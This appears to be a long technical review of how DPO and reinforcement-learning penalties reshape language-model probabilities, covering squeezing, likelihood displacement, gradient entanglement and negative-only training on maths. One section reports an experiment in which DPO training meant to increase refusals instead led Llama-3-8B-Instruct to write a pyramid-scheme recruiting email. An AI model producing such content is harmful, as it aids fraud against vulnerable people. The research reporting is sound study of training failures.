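The table treats the four kinds of reply to the repotting question as independent options. The step size is 1, which is much larger than in real training but shows the effect in a few steps.

| | Asks which plant | Answers plainly | Answers with uncertainty | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| One push on the question | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
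| Two pushes on the question | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Three pushes on the question | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Five pushes on the question | under 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| One push on declining | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Three pushes on declining | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.12 | under 0.01 |

The question is the model's most probable reply at the start, so the first push against it doesn't lower the probability of any other reply. The plain answer gains most, but the uncertain answer gains as well. By the third push, the question has little probability left to lose. It loses 0.06 while the plain answer gains 0.12, and the other 0.06 comes from the uncertain answer and the refusal. After five pushes, the uncertain answer has dropped from 0.20 to 0.07, although no rater objected to it.

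Pushing down the refusal immediately lowers the probability of the uncertain answer too. After three pushes, refusals have lost only 0.05 of probability, but the question has gained 0.12, mostly from the uncertain answer.

In this simple model, a plausible answer is at first safer to penalise than an implausible one. Training starts to harm the other answers if it keeps pushing the plausible one down after it has become rare. The shrinking weight on DPO's updates slows this only slightly. With $\beta$ at 0.1, three pushes on the question would lower that weight only from 0.50 to 0.41.

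Penalising the question is still harmful. If asking was the right thing to do, the first push has already nearly halved the probability of asking. The squeezing effect causes a further loss of probability among answers that the label didn't mention.

### From four options to a language model

Ren and Sutherland place this calculation inside a more general account of what one training step does. Training on a prompt $x_u$ changes the model's log-probabilities on another prompt $x_o$ by approximately

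$$\Delta\log\pi(y\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x_o)\,\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\,\mathcal{G}(x_u,y_u)$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the push that the loss exerts on the logits of the training example $y_u$. For a penalty, it produces the changes in the logits derived above. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly a push on one prompt carries over to another. In a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, for example, learning from an image of a 4 also raised the probability of "4" for images of a 9, because the two look alike. $\mathcal{A}$ converts the changes in logits into changes in log-probability. The plant example involves a single prompt, so $\mathcal{K}$ plays little part in it. In a real model, $\mathcal{K}$ spreads a penalty to answers that resemble the penalised one, as the next section explains.

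For a softmax on top of fixed features, Ren and Sutherland prove two results about a penalty. The penalised option always loses probability, and the most likely of the other options always gains. They also describe three tendencies, which have exceptions:

- Options that were already likely tend to rise, and unlikely ones tend to fall.
- The more concentrated the probabilities are, the more options fall. In an extreme case, everything except the favourite loses.
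- The rarer the penalised option is, the more the rest lose to the favourite.

A classifier that chooses among 50 classes illustrates these tendencies. When all the classes were about equally likely, penalising one spread its probability evenly over the rest. When the classifier instead strongly favoured classes 5 to 11, penalising class 11, the most likely, moved its probability to classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the others almost unchanged. Penalising class 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, greatly raised the probability of class 11 and lowered that of every other class, including 6, 9 and 10. The effect was stronger with 1,000 classes, possibly because the effective step size was also larger. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens and usually gives only a few of them much probability, so it is more like the classifier that strongly favoured a few classes.

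### Measurements under off-policy DPO

To see whether this happens in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained several small ones (Pythia and Qwen1.5, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters) on 5,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF and 5,000 from UltraFeedback, another public dataset. People or other models had written the answers, so the model being trained gave many of the rejected ones a low probability. For 500 of the prompts, the researchers tracked the probability of the chosen and rejected answers, ChatGPT's rewordings of both, answers to other questions, and scrambled text.

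During DPO, the margin between the chosen and rejected answers kept growing, as intended, but both lost probability. Rewordings of the chosen answers lost probability faster than the chosen answers themselves, and rewordings of the rejected answers lost it faster still. Answers to other questions and scrambled text also became less likely, and much faster than they had during supervised fine-tuning at a similar learning rate.

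The missing probability went to the model's most likely token at each position, given the preceding words of the chosen answer. In one run, the total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Each one-unit rise multiplies a probability by about 2.7. During supervised fine-tuning, the log-probability of the chosen answers had risen only from −130 to −90.

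Strung together, the favourite tokens may not make a good or even grammatical answer, because each one continues the chosen answer and not the other favourites. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the rise in these tokens' probability helps explain why models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase after long DPO training. One of their models kept thanking the user and wishing them a good day.

Of these losses, the fall in reworded chosen answers is the most relevant to reasonable behaviour. Rewordings that kept a chosen answer's meaning should have been about as good as the original, but DPO made them less likely. Scrambled text is useless as an answer, so its decline matters only as a sign that the downward pressure is general.

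Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, report similar measurements for Pythia-410M on HH-RLHF. The table gives the change in log-probability during DPO.

| Type of answer | Change |
|---|---|
| Chosen | −11.90 |
| Rejected | −26.35 |
| Unrelated | −27.55 |
| The model's favourite tokens | +5.85 |

Unrelated answers fell slightly further than the rejected ones, although they had no labels. To test whether the damage comes from pushing down answers that are already improbable, Mouiche and Bahi weakened the penalty when the rejected answer had a low probability. In one version, unrelated answers fell by only 1.42 units and the chosen answers rose by 1.17. This removed most of the damage, but the margin between chosen and rejected answers grew by 8.48 units instead of 14.45, about 40% less.

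Ren and Sutherland tested the same idea differently. Before running DPO on Qwen1.5-1.8B, they fine-tuned it on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones, so that the rejected answers were no longer improbable when the penalties began. Before DPO, this model won about 47% of comparisons with the ordinary one. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude, and the favourite tokens had gained less probability. But when Mouiche and Bahi tried the method on Pythia-410M, it did little for the chosen answers, which fell by 12.20 units, about as far as with plain DPO. The loss among unrelated answers did shrink, from 27.55 to 20.27.

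Most of these DPO runs made five or more passes through the data, whereas developers typically make one. The measurements are therefore better evidence of the effect's direction than of its usual size.

### Does the probability scatter or concentrate?

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, describe the same trouble differently. They name three properties of DPO: a drastic drop in rejected answers, a degradation into merely suppressing them, and a dispersion of probability to answers outside the dataset. They derive the first two from the slopes of the DPO loss with respect to $p_w$ and $p_l$, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers:

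$$\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial p_l}{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial p_w}\right|=\frac{p_w}{p_l}$$

DPO's loss is equally sensitive to changes in the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. In terms of raw probability, if the chosen answer is a hundred times as likely as the rejected one, the loss is a hundred times as sensitive to a change in the rejected answer's probability as to an equal change in the chosen answer's. But a rare answer's probability also changes less when its logit changes, so this ratio alone doesn't show that the penalty overwhelms the reward.

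The more useful evidence comes from the paper's experiments on a toy model with four prompts and ten possible answers, two of which never appeared in the training pairs. When the chosen and rejected answers both began with a probability of 0.12, the probability of the chosen ones rose at first, then declined as probability moved to the two unseen answers. A further simulation imitated off-policy data by starting some answers at 0.02. The model did best when both kinds of answer began at 0.12. The probability of the best answer then peaked at about 0.6, and little probability leaked away.

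Yan and colleagues say the lost probability disperses randomly, which seems to contradict the squeezing effect, where it concentrates on the tokens that were already most likely. In both accounts the probability moves to answers outside the dataset, as *Rethinking DPO* also reports. But a toy model with only two unseen answers can hardly distinguish dispersion from concentration. Ren and Sutherland tracked many kinds of unseen text and found that nearly all of it became less likely while the most likely tokens became even more likely, which supports concentration.

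Yan and colleagues also trained two real models, Baichuan2-13B and Baichuan2-33B, on maths problems. In the off-policy data, the chosen answers were the dataset's solutions and the rejected answers came from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model. GPT-4 marked the trained models' answers out of 5, and the table shows the share that got full marks.

| Training | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 44.5% |
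| Both answers on-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Only the rejected answer on-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Only the chosen answer on-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Neither on-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The smaller model's results fit the theory well, because it became worse than the untrained model whenever the rejected answers came from a source other than the model itself. The larger model's results fit much less well, because it improved by two points with entirely off-policy data and never fell far below its starting point. The sources also differed in quality and style, so even the smaller model's results can't be attributed to probability alone.

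### Why off-policy penalties are riskier

An off-policy dataset can do harm in two ways. It may contain rejected answers that the model would rarely have given, and it keeps presenting the same rejected answers even as the model becomes less likely to give them. On-policy training largely avoids the second problem, because a model rarely samples an answer that it has learned not to give.

For the question about the plant, each off-policy push lowers the logit by $1-p_y$ (with a step size of 1), which is 0.60 at the start and 0.98 after three pushes. On-policy training penalises the question only when the model generates it, so the average push is $p_y(1-p_y)$, which is 0.24 at the start and 0.02 after the same three pushes. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) derives the same expression for a penalised token. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026)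 finds that every other token's logit rises in proportion to the product of its own probability and the penalised token's, so these rises also shrink as the penalised token becomes rare, though likely tokens still gain most.

Off-policy reinforcement learning carries the same risk. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) examines REINFORCE, a basic method that raises or lowers an answer's log-probability according to its reward. Given a fixed set of bad answers, REINFORCE can improve its objective without limit by driving the probability of just one of them towards zero. In the paper's experiments with Llama 3 8B on school maths problems, REINFORCE damaged the model substantially as training became more off-policy. PPO stopped improving, and DPO held up better than either.

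PPO and GRPO normally limit repeated penalties. They reuse each batch of answers for several updates, but ignore a penalty on a token once the token's probability has fallen by more than a set fraction, often 20%, since the model wrote the answer. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2025) relaxed this limit in *BAPO*, so that more penalties on unlikely tokens took effect. Performance fell, and the model's probabilities became concentrated more quickly. They also point out that penalties can outweigh rewards because models write longer answers to hard questions and get more of them wrong.

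On-policy sampling doesn't fully remove the squeezing effect, because even the model's own answers contain some unlikely tokens. *SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of a known weakness of GRPO to penalties on such tokens. GRPO makes a model more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but does much less to improve its chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, which requires a variety of approaches. In the paper's runs, the chance of success within 128 attempts didn't rise steadily with more training. Because GRPO also rewards correct answers, these runs don't show how much of the lost variety was due to penalties.

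Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested rewards and penalties separately in *Beyond the Sampled Token*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, using ordinary GRPO, rewards only or penalties only. Ordinary GRPO concentrated probability on the most likely token at each step. Training with rewards only concentrated it further, while training with penalties only still concentrated it, but more slowly. In on-policy training, then, rewards seem to narrow a model's answers more than penalties do. Peng and colleagues recommend a stronger penalty when the token in a wrong answer was the model's most likely choice, since that flattens the distribution.

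### What the four options leave out

A real model applies a softmax at every token instead of choosing between whole options such as "asks which plant it is", and the label covers one particular wording. If the rejected answer is "Which plant do you have?", the penalty on "Which" moves probability to other likely openings, such as the start of the plain answer. By the fourth word, the text already reads "Which plant do", so probability can only move to other ways of finishing that sentence. Some of it may go to another wording of the same question. An answer can be improbable even when each of its tokens is likely, so Mouiche and Bahi judge rarity from the token probabilities.

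The plant example also leaves out the chosen answer. When the chosen and rejected answers follow exactly the same text, DPO's two pushes cancel out in their effect on all other logits. The other options then lose probability only because the chosen one gains it. By this reasoning, DPO shouldn't cause any squeezing, but measurements show that it does.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* offers an explanation. If the chosen answer starts "I think" and the rejected one starts "I don't believe", the upward and downward pushes cancel fully only at the first token, "I", where the preceding text is identical. Once the answers diverge, each push acts in a different context, and the squeezing can build up over the length of the answer.

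The thesis tested this with a simple model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before it. The chosen and rejected sequences were both random, so there was nothing to learn. Training on the chosen sequences alone made the predictions flatter, because it raised the probability of different tokens. Adding equally strong penalties on the rejected sequences made the predictions much more concentrated, because each penalty also raised the probability of whichever token was already most likely.

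The probability of certain texts can also change without a change in what the model can do, according to the thesis. A good answer may become less likely while an equally good wording replaces it, and the user would notice no difference. In the plant example, however, the plain answer replaces the uncertain one, so a user with an orchid would get confident advice that suits most houseplants but not theirs.

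## Why do good answers fall along with the bad ones they resemble?

A language model computes all its answers with the same parameters, so training that makes one answer less likely also affects answers that the model represents similarly. If the rejected answer in a preference pair closely resembles the chosen one, the chosen answer can lose probability too, even while the training loss falls as it should. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement.

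The DPO runs described earlier, on Pythia and Qwen models, showed this pattern, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that report it. In an extreme example from *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, was trained for 1,000 passes over 100 preference pairs. The average log-probability of the chosen answers fell from −247 to −308, while the gap between them and the rejected answers grew from 12 to 129.

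### What different answers have in common

A language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers called the hidden embedding, $h$. Every token $z$ in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, its unembedding $W_z$. To get the token's logit, the model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. This sum, the inner product $\langle W_z,h\rangle$, is large when the two lists point in similar directions. Training adjusts both the unembeddings and the network that produces $h$.

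Some analyses don't account for the parameters that answers share. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the rule that DPO makes an answer more likely if it wins comparisons more often than the model predicts. Under this rule, an answer that never appears in the dataset receives no update. In a real model, its probability can still change, because training on other answers changes the parameters it depends on.

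The effects of rewards also spread to similar answers. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone also made the rejected answers more likely, and the two kinds of answer stayed close in probability.

Training can also carry over from one prompt to another. Suppose each answer is a single token, and training on a prompt $\tilde x$ favours $\tilde y_w$ over $\tilde y_l$. Razin and colleagues show that the log-probability of answer $z$ to a different prompt $x$ then changes in proportion to

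$$\langle h_x,h_{\tilde x}\rangle\,\big(\mathbf 1[z=\tilde y_w]-\mathbf 1[z=\tilde y_l]-\pi(\tilde y_w\mid x)+\pi(\tilde y_l\mid x)\big)$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The inner product measures how similarly the model represents the two prompts.

In the pair about repotting, the raters chose the plain answer over the question. Suppose that on a prompt about a medicine, the model asks a question with probability 0.6 and answers plainly with probability 0.3. The bracket for asking is then $-1-0.3+0.6=-0.7$, so the repotting label makes the model less likely to ask about the medicine, as long as the inner product is positive.

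### How preferring "No" to "Never" can produce "Yes"

When the chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ are single tokens, the gap between their log-probabilities is

$$\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)=\langle W_{y_w}-W_{y_l},\,h\rangle$$

Training can widen this gap by moving $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$. This changes the logit of every token $z$ by an amount proportional to $\langle W_z,\,W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle$, so the tokens that gain most are those whose unembeddings point furthest in that direction, and these may not include the chosen token.

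An invented example with two-number embeddings shows how this can happen. The first number measures how strongly a word denies something, and the second measures how plain the word is. "No" is $(2,1)$ and "Never" is $(3,0)$. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $h$ in the direction $(2,1)-(3,0)=(-1,1)$.

| Token | Unembedding | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
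|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Never | (3, 0) | −3 | 0.05 | under 0.01 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

"Never" is a stronger denial than "No", so moving from "Never" towards "No" also moves away from denial and towards "Yes". The odds of "No" against "Never" rise from 17 to about 126, so the DPO loss falls, even though the model now usually outputs "Yes".

The example leaves out the changes to the unembeddings, which always favour the chosen token. Whether that token gains or loses overall depends on the balance. Razin and colleagues prove that its log-probability is pushed down harder the larger this quantity is:

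$$\langle W_{y_w},W_{y_l}\rangle+\sum_{z\neq y_w,y_l}\pi(z\mid x)\,\langle W_z,\,W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle$$

The inner product before the sum is large when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings, and the sum is large when other likely tokens have unembeddings that point in the direction training is moving $h$.

To test this, the researchers used prompts that ask a model whether it would say a given statement, such as the claim that the end justifies the means. They first fine-tuned three models on one-word replies, then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt. They repeated this for up to ten prompts and discarded runs in which the loss rose. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability between any two steps, averaged over the runs.

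| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another spelling of "no"; "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
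| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, as when probability moves from "Yes" to "yes". They call it catastrophic when those answers are substantially worse, as when probability moves from "No" to "Yes". In these runs, catastrophic displacement appeared only when the chosen and rejected words had similar meanings.

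The result is less alarming than the table suggests because the falls were temporary in four of the six settings, where the chosen word was more likely after 100 steps than before DPO began. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average after five steps. By step 25, most of the probability had moved to a lowercase "no" with a leading space, and by step 100 nearly all of it was on spellings of "no". If training had stopped at step five, the model would often have agreed with statements it was meant to reject, but training for 100 steps largely corrected this.

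A rival explanation attributes displacement to the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO. *From r to Q* (2024) starts from an identity about answers sampled from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\le 0$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are, is never negative, so the average log-probability of chosen answers is highest when the model matches their distribution. If supervised fine-tuning has already made the reference model match it, any further change must lower that average. In the paper's summarisation experiments, training lowered the probability of chosen answers when supervised fine-tuning came first, but not when it was skipped. *MaPPO* (2025) summarises the argument as showing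 that DPO inevitably lowers the probability of chosen answers, but this follows only if the reference model matches their distribution well.

Razin and colleagues also found displacement without supervised fine-tuning. For example, the probability of "Yes" in Llama-3-8B fell from 0.94 to 0.10 when the rejected word was "No". But without that stage, words with a different meaning gained noticeably only in Gemma-2B, so supervised fine-tuning may make catastrophic displacement more common.

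### Measuring similarity in longer answers

A longer answer has a hidden embedding for each position, because the model computes a new one before every token. Razin and colleagues found that displacement then also depends on the inner products between the hidden embeddings of the two answers. They condensed this into the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $a$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings along the chosen answer and $b$ the sum along the rejected one:

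$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle a,b\rangle-\lVert a\rVert^2,\qquad a=\sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|}h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}},\quad b=\sum_{k=1}^{|y_l|}h_{x,\,y_{l,<k}}$$

The score is the overlap between the two answers minus the chosen answer's overlap with itself. A higher score predicts more displacement. Computing it requires running the model over the dataset once, with no training.

The formula simplifies the full theory, in which each inner product has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's predictions. The score sets every coefficient to 1, although on average only about 69% were positive in the models and datasets tested. The theory also assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, and it describes only the immediate direction of change.

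The score still predicted displacement well. The researchers took groups of 512 pairs from across the range of scores in UltraFeedback and trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on each group separately. Chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in low-scoring groups. Two simpler measures didn't predict the losses. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier researchers had proposed. The other compared only the final hidden embeddings.

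The score also depends on length. Over 99% of the inner products for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback were positive, so a long rejected answer adds many positive terms to the score. One high-scoring pair contained two tutorials for a fishtail braid, a chosen one of 268 tokens and a rejected one of 564. A low-scoring pair contained a full recipe for crab bisque and a 16-token non-answer. To remove this bias, a length-normalised version of the score replaces the sums $a$ and $b$ with averages.

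### Training a model to refuse made it refuse less

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chatbots, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. They took 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, and trained on 85% of them. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. The researchers marked refusals as preferred over compliant answers, and used a reward model to choose between two answers of the same type.

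Both models already refused most of the prompts, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. In one pair, the request was for an email recruiting retired women to a pyramid scheme, and each answer consisted of a one-sentence refusal and an offer of other help.

After one pass of DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on the held-out prompts. Llama now wrote the pyramid-scheme email. Nothing in the training data rewarded compliance over refusal, so the drop in refusals wasn't the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

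The researchers compared three remedies. The first added a supervised term to the loss to directly raise the probability of the chosen answers. The second replaced the pairs with "gold" ones, each with a refusal and a compliant answer, which came from various models and were labelled by people. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, about 18 pairs. The table shows how the average log-probability of the chosen answers changed.

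| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Didn't fall |
| DPO, gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Didn't fall |
| DPO, filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the supervised term |

Filtering produced more refusals than the supervised term did, but the chosen refusals still lost a lot of probability. Most of that probability must have moved to other refusals, which would make the loss mostly benign. A developer who watched only the log-probability of chosen answers would have thought the filtered run was failing, even though it was working better than the run with the supervised term.

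Training on 18 pairs also involves far fewer updates than training on 370. That could explain why the filtered models lost fewer refusals, but not why they gained some. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more made refusals fall again.

Pairs with two refusals, or with two compliant answers, tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of compliant answers, lowered refusal rates about as much as training on the full dataset. A developer might therefore get much of the filter's benefit just by pairing refusals with compliant answers, as the gold pairs do.

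The size of the fall may not be typical. The researchers chose the highest learning rate at which training remained stable, which for the original pairs was 50 times the rate in their single-prompt experiments. Llama also complied with about a quarter of the prompts before training, so the lost probability was likely to shift to compliance. Razin and colleagues don't claim that catastrophic displacement always happens, and they note that many developers have used DPO successfully.

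### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, reach the same danger by a more general route. Let $g_w$ be the gradient that raises the chosen answer's log-probability, and $g_l$ the one that raises the rejected answer's. A DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w-g_l$. For a small step, the two log-probabilities change by approximately

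$$\Delta\log\pi_w\approx C\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_l\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

where $C$ is a positive number that includes the step size. Both changes contain the inner product of the gradients, so neither answer can move independently of the other. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. The chosen answer rises and the rejected answer falls only if

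$$\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\;<\;\min\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2,\lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

Suppose the chosen answer's gradient has length 2 and the rejected answer's has length 3. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, their inner product is 3, so the chosen answer's log-probability rises by $C$ and the rejected answer's falls by $6C$. If the gradients are more alike, with a cosine of 0.8, the inner product is 4.8, so the chosen answer's log-probability falls by $0.8C$ and the rejected answer's by $4.2C$. The margin grows in both cases, because its change is $C\lVert g_w-g_l\rVert^2$, which is positive whenever the gradients differ.

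If the chosen answer has the longer gradient, the same entanglement can make both answers more likely, which is a problem when the aim is to suppress the rejected one. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected answer had the longer gradient, which fits the more common pattern of both answers becoming less likely.

The chosen answer becomes less likely when $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ is positive. The CHES score has the same form, with summed hidden embeddings in place of gradients, and gives an estimate of the entanglement that takes little computation.

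Much of the entanglement comes from words the good and bad answers share. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, using pairs of answers that differed in a single word. When the answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", the probability of the chosen answer rose. When both continued with "sentiment", it fell, and when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement", it fell further.

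DPO raises the probability of the shared words after "Positive" in the chosen answer and lowers it after "Negative" in the rejected one. Because the model represents these two contexts similarly, each update partly undoes the other. If the model assigns the shared words a higher probability in the chosen answer, the downward update is stronger, and every further shared word adds to the fall in that answer's probability. The gradients for some of the shared words were almost identical in the two answers, although those for "Positive" and "Negative" pointed in opposing directions.

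This experiment is stronger evidence that shared words matter than that the exact condition holds. In the runs with shared endings, the measured gradients satisfied the condition, but the probability of the chosen answers still fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the approximation for small steps was too inaccurate.

*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) has further evidence about shared words. Leaving frequent tokens out of the calculation made the chosen and rejected gradients less similar at every checkpoint measured. The paper doesn't present this as a general fix for entanglement.

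An almost correct answer and its correction often share most of their words. In the example about Parisian restaurants, the correction changed a count and kept the conclusion, so training would have made the same sound conclusion more likely in one answer and less likely in the other. But discarding all such pairs would remove examples that can show a model exactly what was wrong. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that pairs of similar answers may hold useful information even when they are unsuitable for a loss based on the margin.

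### Unlikely answers and similar answers

Displacement involves more than the squeezing effect. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden embeddings stay fixed and each answer is one token, DPO never lowers the chosen answer's probability, because the push in its favour outweighs any squeezing. Yuan and colleagues obtain a similar result under the same restriction. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which DPO's two pushes cancelled for every other token. Chosen answers become less likely in real models because training also changes the hidden embeddings, and because once longer answers diverge, the model predicts their remaining tokens from different contexts.

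Squeezing is worst when the model was very unlikely to give the rejected answer, but displacement through similarity can occur even when the model often gives that answer. In the refusal experiment, the models had written all the rejected answers themselves.

Using a model's own answers therefore reduces the risk of squeezing but may increase the risk from similarity, since two samples from one model often resemble each other. Suppose a model writes both "Which plant do you have?" and "What kind of plant is it?", and a rater likes both but prefers the first wording. Training on many such pairs could make the model less likely to ask at all and more likely to give the plain answer, even though the rater wanted only a small change in style.

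By this reasoning, the safest answer to reject is one that the model gives fairly often and that differs clearly from the chosen answer. But a good answer can meet both conditions and still be mislabelled as bad, as when a clarifying question is rejected in favour of a plain answer.

### Does displacement matter in larger models?

Yuan and colleagues saw the likelihood of chosen and rejected answers fall together when they trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B with DPO to summarise online posts. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether such falls make a model worse. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and Cohere's 35-billion-parameter Command R with DPO and two related methods, on datasets of about 63,000 and over 100,000 answer pairs. They then used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers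 to 433 prompts with those of other chatbots.

Shi and colleagues found that keeping the probability of the chosen answers high didn't reliably produce better answers. As the log-probability of the chosen answers increased, the win rate tended to rise and then fall, and a curve of that shape fitted the results about a quarter more closely than a straight line did. A higher log-probability went with better recall of facts, but a slightly lower one went with more varied answers and better results on new prompts. They conclude that a limited loss of probability is useful.

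Two proposed signs that the loss has gone too far concern the ten tokens the model considers most likely at each step. If probability spreads out among the ten and then concentrates on fewer of them, tokens outside the chosen answers may be taking over. If the ten tokens' total probability falls, the model's output is becoming more random.

These results suggest that displacement is often benign in general-purpose training, even in a model four times the size of the one that stopped refusing, but they don't show whether larger models are safe from catastrophic displacement. The reward model scored overall quality across varied prompts, so a good average could hide the loss of a narrower behaviour, such as refusing a dangerous request or asking which plant the user has.

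## When does penalising a plausible but wrong answer help?

Penalties work best when an answer is certainly wrong and the model can already produce a better one. Mathematics often meets both conditions, because a program can compare a model's final answer with the correct one, and many models can solve a problem on some attempts but not others. Researchers have improved models' mathematics by penalising wrong answers alone.

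### Training on mistakes alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues split reinforcement learning into negative-only training, which used only the model's wrong answers and made them less likely, and positive-only training, which used only its correct answers and made them more likely. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition problems, and sampled eight answers to each problem from the model itself.

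They measured the results by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. To estimate it, they sampled $n=256$ answers to each problem, counted the correct ones, $c$, and averaged this quantity over all problems:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The subtracted ratio is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the 256 are all wrong. A problem with eight correct answers scores 3% for one attempt but 66% for 32. Pass@1 therefore measures how often a model is right, and pass@256 shows whether it can still find a solution in 256 attempts.

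| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

On MATH, training with penalties alone raised first-attempt accuracy by 12.5 points, compared with 13.1 for GRPO, and the model could still solve as many problems in 256 attempts as before training. Training with rewards alone made the model's answers less varied, and it did worse than the untrained model when given four or more attempts per problem. The AIME results are consistent with this, but AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 46.7% to 53.3% amounts to two problems.

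The second model, Qwen3-4B, has a "thinking" mode in which it reasons at length and solves 94.5% of MATH problems on the first attempt. The researchers trained it with this mode switched off. Negative-only training raised its score to 94.0% and GRPO to 93.9%, while positive-only training didn't improve it. The penalties seem to have brought out an ability the model already had.

### Why the penalty fades

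As the repotting example showed, on-policy training pushes down a penalised token with probability $p$ by $p(1-p)$ on average, so the push nearly stops once the model rarely makes the mistake. The push is also small when the model is almost certain of a token, at about 0.01 for a probability of 0.99 compared with 0.25 for 0.5. This protects grammar and common phrases, which appear in both right and wrong answers.

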